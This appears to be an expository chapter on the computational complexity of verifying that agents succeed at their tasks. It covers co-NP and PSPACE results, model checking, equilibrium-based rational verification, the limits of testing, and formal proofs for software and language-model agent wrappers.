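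## Checking a particular agent

The agent verification problem is to determine whether a given agent always succeeds at its task. *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification* (Wooldridge and Dunne, 2001) relates the difficulty of this problem to the difficulty of judging whether a single run succeeded. Judging a run is easy for achievement and maintenance tasks, because a program only has to look through the run's states.

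### Proving that an agent fails

One failing run is enough to prove that an agent fails. Assume that the environment is bounded and that the agent's program, like the program for τ, runs in polynomial time. Anyone who receives a supposed failing run can check it as follows:

1. For each action in the run, give the agent the run up to that point and confirm that it picks this action.
2. For each state after e0, confirm that τ allows it as a next state.
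3. For a maintenance task, confirm that the run contains a bad state. For an achievement task, confirm that it contains no goal state and cannot continue.

This takes about b calls to each program. Every no answer therefore has a short certificate, so verification is in co-NP. It is co-NP-complete because it is already co-NP-hard for Stewart's one-action environments, where only one agent is possible.

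In the running example, suppose an agent plays F at e0 and then gives x3 the opposite value from x2. The run e0 F f go w T lose proves that it can fail. To confirm that the agent that starts with T succeeds, we have to check two runs, one for each possible response, and the number of runs doubles with every further response.

The difficulty of verification depends on the agent's time limit. The agent described earlier, which searches all possible runs before each move, succeeds whenever any agent can, so verifying it amounts to solving the design problem, which is PSPACE-complete. Stewart classifies the basic verification problem as PSPACE-complete. This fits versions in which running the agent or judging a run can be very hard. But the version with fast programs is in co-NP, so it cannot be PSPACE-complete unless co-NP and PSPACE are the same class.

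### When a single run is hard to judge

Suppose an agent accepts or refuses delivery orders during the day, and succeeds if some timetable lets its vans deliver everything it accepted. Judging a run is an NP problem, because a timetable is easy to check but may be hard to find. Presenting a failing run is no longer enough to prove the agent incorrect, because the proof must also show that no timetable works. The agent is correct if for every run there is a timetable, which puts verification in Π₂ᵖ, the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ in which "for every" comes first.

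The same reasoning works further up the polynomial hierarchy. Σᵤᵖ contains the problems with u alternating quantifiers that begin with "there is", so NP is Σ₁ᵖ. If judging a run is in Σᵤᵖ, then verification is in Πᵤ₊₁ᵖ, because checking every run adds a "for every" quantifier at the front. For some tasks verification is complete for that class, because the environment's moves can set the variables of the first quantifier while the success test evaluates the rest of the formula. If the success test already begins with "for every", the two quantifiers merge and verification is no harder than judging one run.

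The effect also disappears when judging a run is PSPACE-complete. A program can go through the runs one at a time, reusing the same memory for each, so verification is then PSPACE-complete too. Design is in the same class, so checking an agent is as hard as finding one.

### Checking compared with finding

For achievement and maintenance tasks, checking a given agent is easier than designing one, unless co-NP equals PSPACE. In a deterministic environment, checking an agent takes polynomial time because there is only one run to follow, while designing one is NP-complete.

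Checking can nevertheless be harder than finding if the environment is simple and the agent is complicated, because a designer can choose a simple agent but a checker must handle whichever agent is given. For example, suppose an environment sets n variables one after another and then lets the agent play T to win or F to lose. The environment has no history dependence, and an agent that always plays T succeeds. But if the given agent evaluates a formula in the n variables and plays T only if the formula is true, verifying it requires deciding whether the formula is true under all assignments, which is co-NP-complete.

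Developers can therefore make verification easier by building agents with little memory. If the environment is history-independent and the agent is reactive, we can draw the environment as a graph, keep only the arrows for the actions the agent chooses, and look for a path to a bad state. To check achievement, we look instead for a loop or dead end that the agent can reach without passing a goal. Both searches take polynomial time and work even when runs have no length limit. An agent with m memory states makes the graph at most m times larger.

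Verification is undecidable in history-dependent environments without a limit. The environment that simulates a program M behaves the same way whatever the agent does, so verifying any agent there would decide whether M halts.

### What testing can find

Most developers test their agents instead of verifying them. Consider an agent whose environment makes 20 two-way choices, and which fails on exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 resulting runs. If a tester makes the environment's choices at random, a thousand tests find the failure with probability

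1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

About 727,000 tests give an even chance of finding it. Trying every run once takes 17 minutes if each run lasts a millisecond, but two years if each lasts a minute.

A thousand tests without a failure still show with 95% confidence that the agent fails on less than about 0.3% of runs drawn in the same way. That may be good enough for an agent that recommends films. But an agent that completes a million runs a day will reach the one bad run about once a day, and an attacker who controls the environment's choices can cause it every time.

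A tester who can read the agent's program can do better by translating the statement "agent and environment follow their programs for b steps and reach a bad state" into a Boolean formula. Each assignment that satisfies the formula describes a failing run. A satisfiability solver can often find such an assignment quickly, and if it proves that none exists, the agent is safe for b steps.

A tester who can only run the agent has no such shortcut. If the tester skips even one of the million runs, the other results can't rule out a failure on that run. This would be true even if P = NP.

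### Large models with short descriptions

Model checking is a widely used method of automatic verification. It decides whether a formula of temporal logic, which describes how a system may develop over time, holds in a model of the system. Jamroga's *Easy Yet Hard* compares several such logics. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express "on every path, the system eventually reaches a goal", which is the verification question once the agent's choices are fixed. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express "this agent has a strategy that ensures a goal", which is the design question. If the model lists every state and transition, model checking is P-complete for both logics and takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula.

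But engineers rarely list every state. A one-page description of 50 switches stands for 2⁵⁰ states, so an algorithm that takes time proportional to the number of states takes time exponential in the length of the description. Measured against that length, CTL is PSPACE-complete and ATL is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Checking and finding had looked equally easy because the list of states was so long. Lomuscio and Raimondi, in *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs against CTLK Specifications*, find that adding statements about what agents know leaves CTL in the same classes, P for listed states and PSPACE for short descriptions.

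These problems are probably harder than co-NP because failing runs, like the plans in STRIPS planning, can be too long to serve as certificates. If the 50 switches work as a binary counter, the system passes through every other state before all the switches are on. In a bounded environment, the limit b prevents such long runs.

Jamroga also gives a case where an agent's limitations make the design problem easier. Two robots push a carriage around a track with three positions, and the carriage moves only if exactly one of them pushes. Robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting when it is at position 0 and pushing when it is at position 2. If the robot cannot tell positions 0 and 2 apart, it has to do the same thing at both, so it cannot use this strategy.

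Finding strategies for such short-sighted, memoryless agents is harder when the model lists every state. A choice in one state also fixes the choice in others, so working backwards from the goal fails. When the model is described briefly instead, the problem is easier because each agent's strategy is a table of its own local states, small enough for a program to guess and check. This makes the problem PSPACE-complete instead of EXPTIME-complete.

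### Agents with goals of their own

The analysis so far treats the environment as an opponent, but the other people or programs in it usually have their own goals. A self-driving car cannot guarantee a safe crossing if other drivers are willing to ram it, though hardly any driver wants to. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) therefore studies whether a controller meets its objective whenever the other agents respond rationally.

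In the running example, suppose another player chooses between t and f and gains something only at t. An agent that plays F at e0 and F at w can lose in principle, but it wins against this player.

The usual standard of rationality is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium whose run satisfies a given property. One can check whether every equilibrium satisfies the property by checking whether any equilibrium violates it.

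Players' goals are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs with operators such as "next" and "until". The problem is then 2EXPTIME-complete, and problems in this class can have running times that grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Increasing n from 5 to 6 raises that number from about 4 billion to about 18 billion billion. Listing every state does not lower this complexity, because even two-player games with LTL goals are 2EXPTIME-complete.

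Simpler goals make the problem much easier. GR(1) formulas say that if certain things happen infinitely often, then certain others do too, for example that a server which keeps receiving requests keeps sending replies. With GR(1) goals, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess which players achieve their goals.
2. For every other player, find the states from which the rest can jointly stop that player from ever achieving its goal.
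3. Delete every move at which such a player could switch to another action and escape from these states.
4. Look for an infinite path through the remaining moves that satisfies the property and the winners' goals.

The threat of punishment keeps the losing players from deviating. Step 2 takes polynomial time, but step 1 has 2ᴺ possible sets of winners for N players, so the method suits games with few players. Gutierrez and colleagues also consider players who maximise their average reward per step.

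| Players' goals | Property | Does some equilibrium have the property? |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Average reward | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Average reward | GR(1) | NP-complete |

These results assume that players see the whole state. With imperfect information, the general problem is undecidable.

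*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a program that checks whether an LTL property holds in some or all equilibria of a game. EVE can also check whether the game has an equilibrium at all. This matters because if there are no equilibria, every property trivially holds in all of them, just as an agent can pass a maintenance test by doing nothing.

Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems*, show that such results depend strongly on how the system is written down. In their model, every agent has an achievement task, and the design question is whether there is an equilibrium in which exactly a given set of agents succeeds. This question is P-complete if the transition rule is a table with a row for each state and combination of actions, and EXPTIME-complete if the rule is a Boolean circuit. Checking given strategies is in PSPACE in both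 cases, with strategies written as finite-state machines in the first and as circuits in the second.

With tables, checking can therefore look harder than finding. As in the example with the formula, a designer can choose convenient strategies, but a checker has to track all the machines it is given simultaneously. Ten machines with ten states each have 10¹⁰ combined states. Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that checking with tables is PSPACE-complete, but their proof covers only games in which one agent moves at a time, which keeps the table short.

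The general case is probably easier. If k agents each have at least two actions, the table has at least 2ᵏ rows, so k is at most the logarithm of the input's length n. The machines then have at most about n^(log n) combined states, far fewer than exponentially many. If the general case were PSPACE-complete, every problem in PSPACE could be solved in about that many steps, which theorists doubt. With circuits, checking is PSPACE-complete and finding is EXPTIME-complete, so finding is again thought to be harder.

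### Proofs about real software

Checking ordinary software is also a verification problem, in which the environment chooses the input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

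The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Even with this limit there are more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs, so no amount of testing could give the same assurance.

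Such proofs are possible because they can cover all runs at once. They can do this with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every step and excludes the bad states. For example, suppose a web crawler is allowed at most 1,000 requests and checks a counter before each one. The statement "the crawler has made at most 1,000 requests" is an invariant, and we can prove it for runs of any length, whatever the websites reply, by examining a single step of the program. Programs that people wrote to be safe often have invariants like this, because the programmers had some reason to expect the code to work.

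The hardness theorems imply that if NP and co-NP differ, some correct agents have no short proof of correctness, but these need not be agents anyone would want to build. A developer can also rewrite a program that is hard to verify, whereas an algorithm for the general problem has to give an answer for every program it receives.

Finding an invariant can still take a lot of ingenuity, and formal verification used to require years of expert work. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work despite their mistakes, because a proof checker, itself a small verified program, rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. Nobody has to read the 1.5 million lines, but a person must still check that the theorem proved is the one the library's users need.

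### Language-model agents

A language-model agent repeatedly gives a language model the record of events so far and carries out the action the model proposes, such as running a command or opening a web page. It fits the definition of an agent as a function from runs to actions if we count any random numbers it uses as choices by the environment. The verification theorems also assume a known environment, a precisely specified task and an agent that can be analyzed.

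The environment is usually unknown. No one can write down τ for the Internet or for the people who send the agent emails, although a developer can for a closed test system. The task is also often inexact. "Never send this file to anyone outside the company" nearly specifies a set of bad states, but "deal with my inbox sensibly" does not. Rational verification would also require knowing the goals of everyone else involved.

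A developer who has the model's weights can run the agent on any history, so a failing run is still a certificate that anyone with the weights can check. But the network has billions of learned parameters, and no programmer has supplied a reason why it should be safe, so there is no obvious invariant. Outside customers can usually only send the model inputs and observe its outputs, like the tester who cannot read the program.

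One way around this is to verify the ordinary software that surrounds the model. We can treat the model as part of the environment, assume that it may propose any action, and prove that the surrounding program never carries out a forbidden one. The proof does not require knowledge of the weights. This method works for maintenance tasks, as long as the software can recognise forbidden actions and nothing else can cause the bad states. It cannot establish that the agent will achieve anything, because the model might propose only useless actions.

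Developers have begun to apply formal methods to agent software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into the proof language Lean. This led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the timing of parallel operations. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it shows the code is correct. A proof applies to a model of the code and a written specification, and either can be wrong. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.
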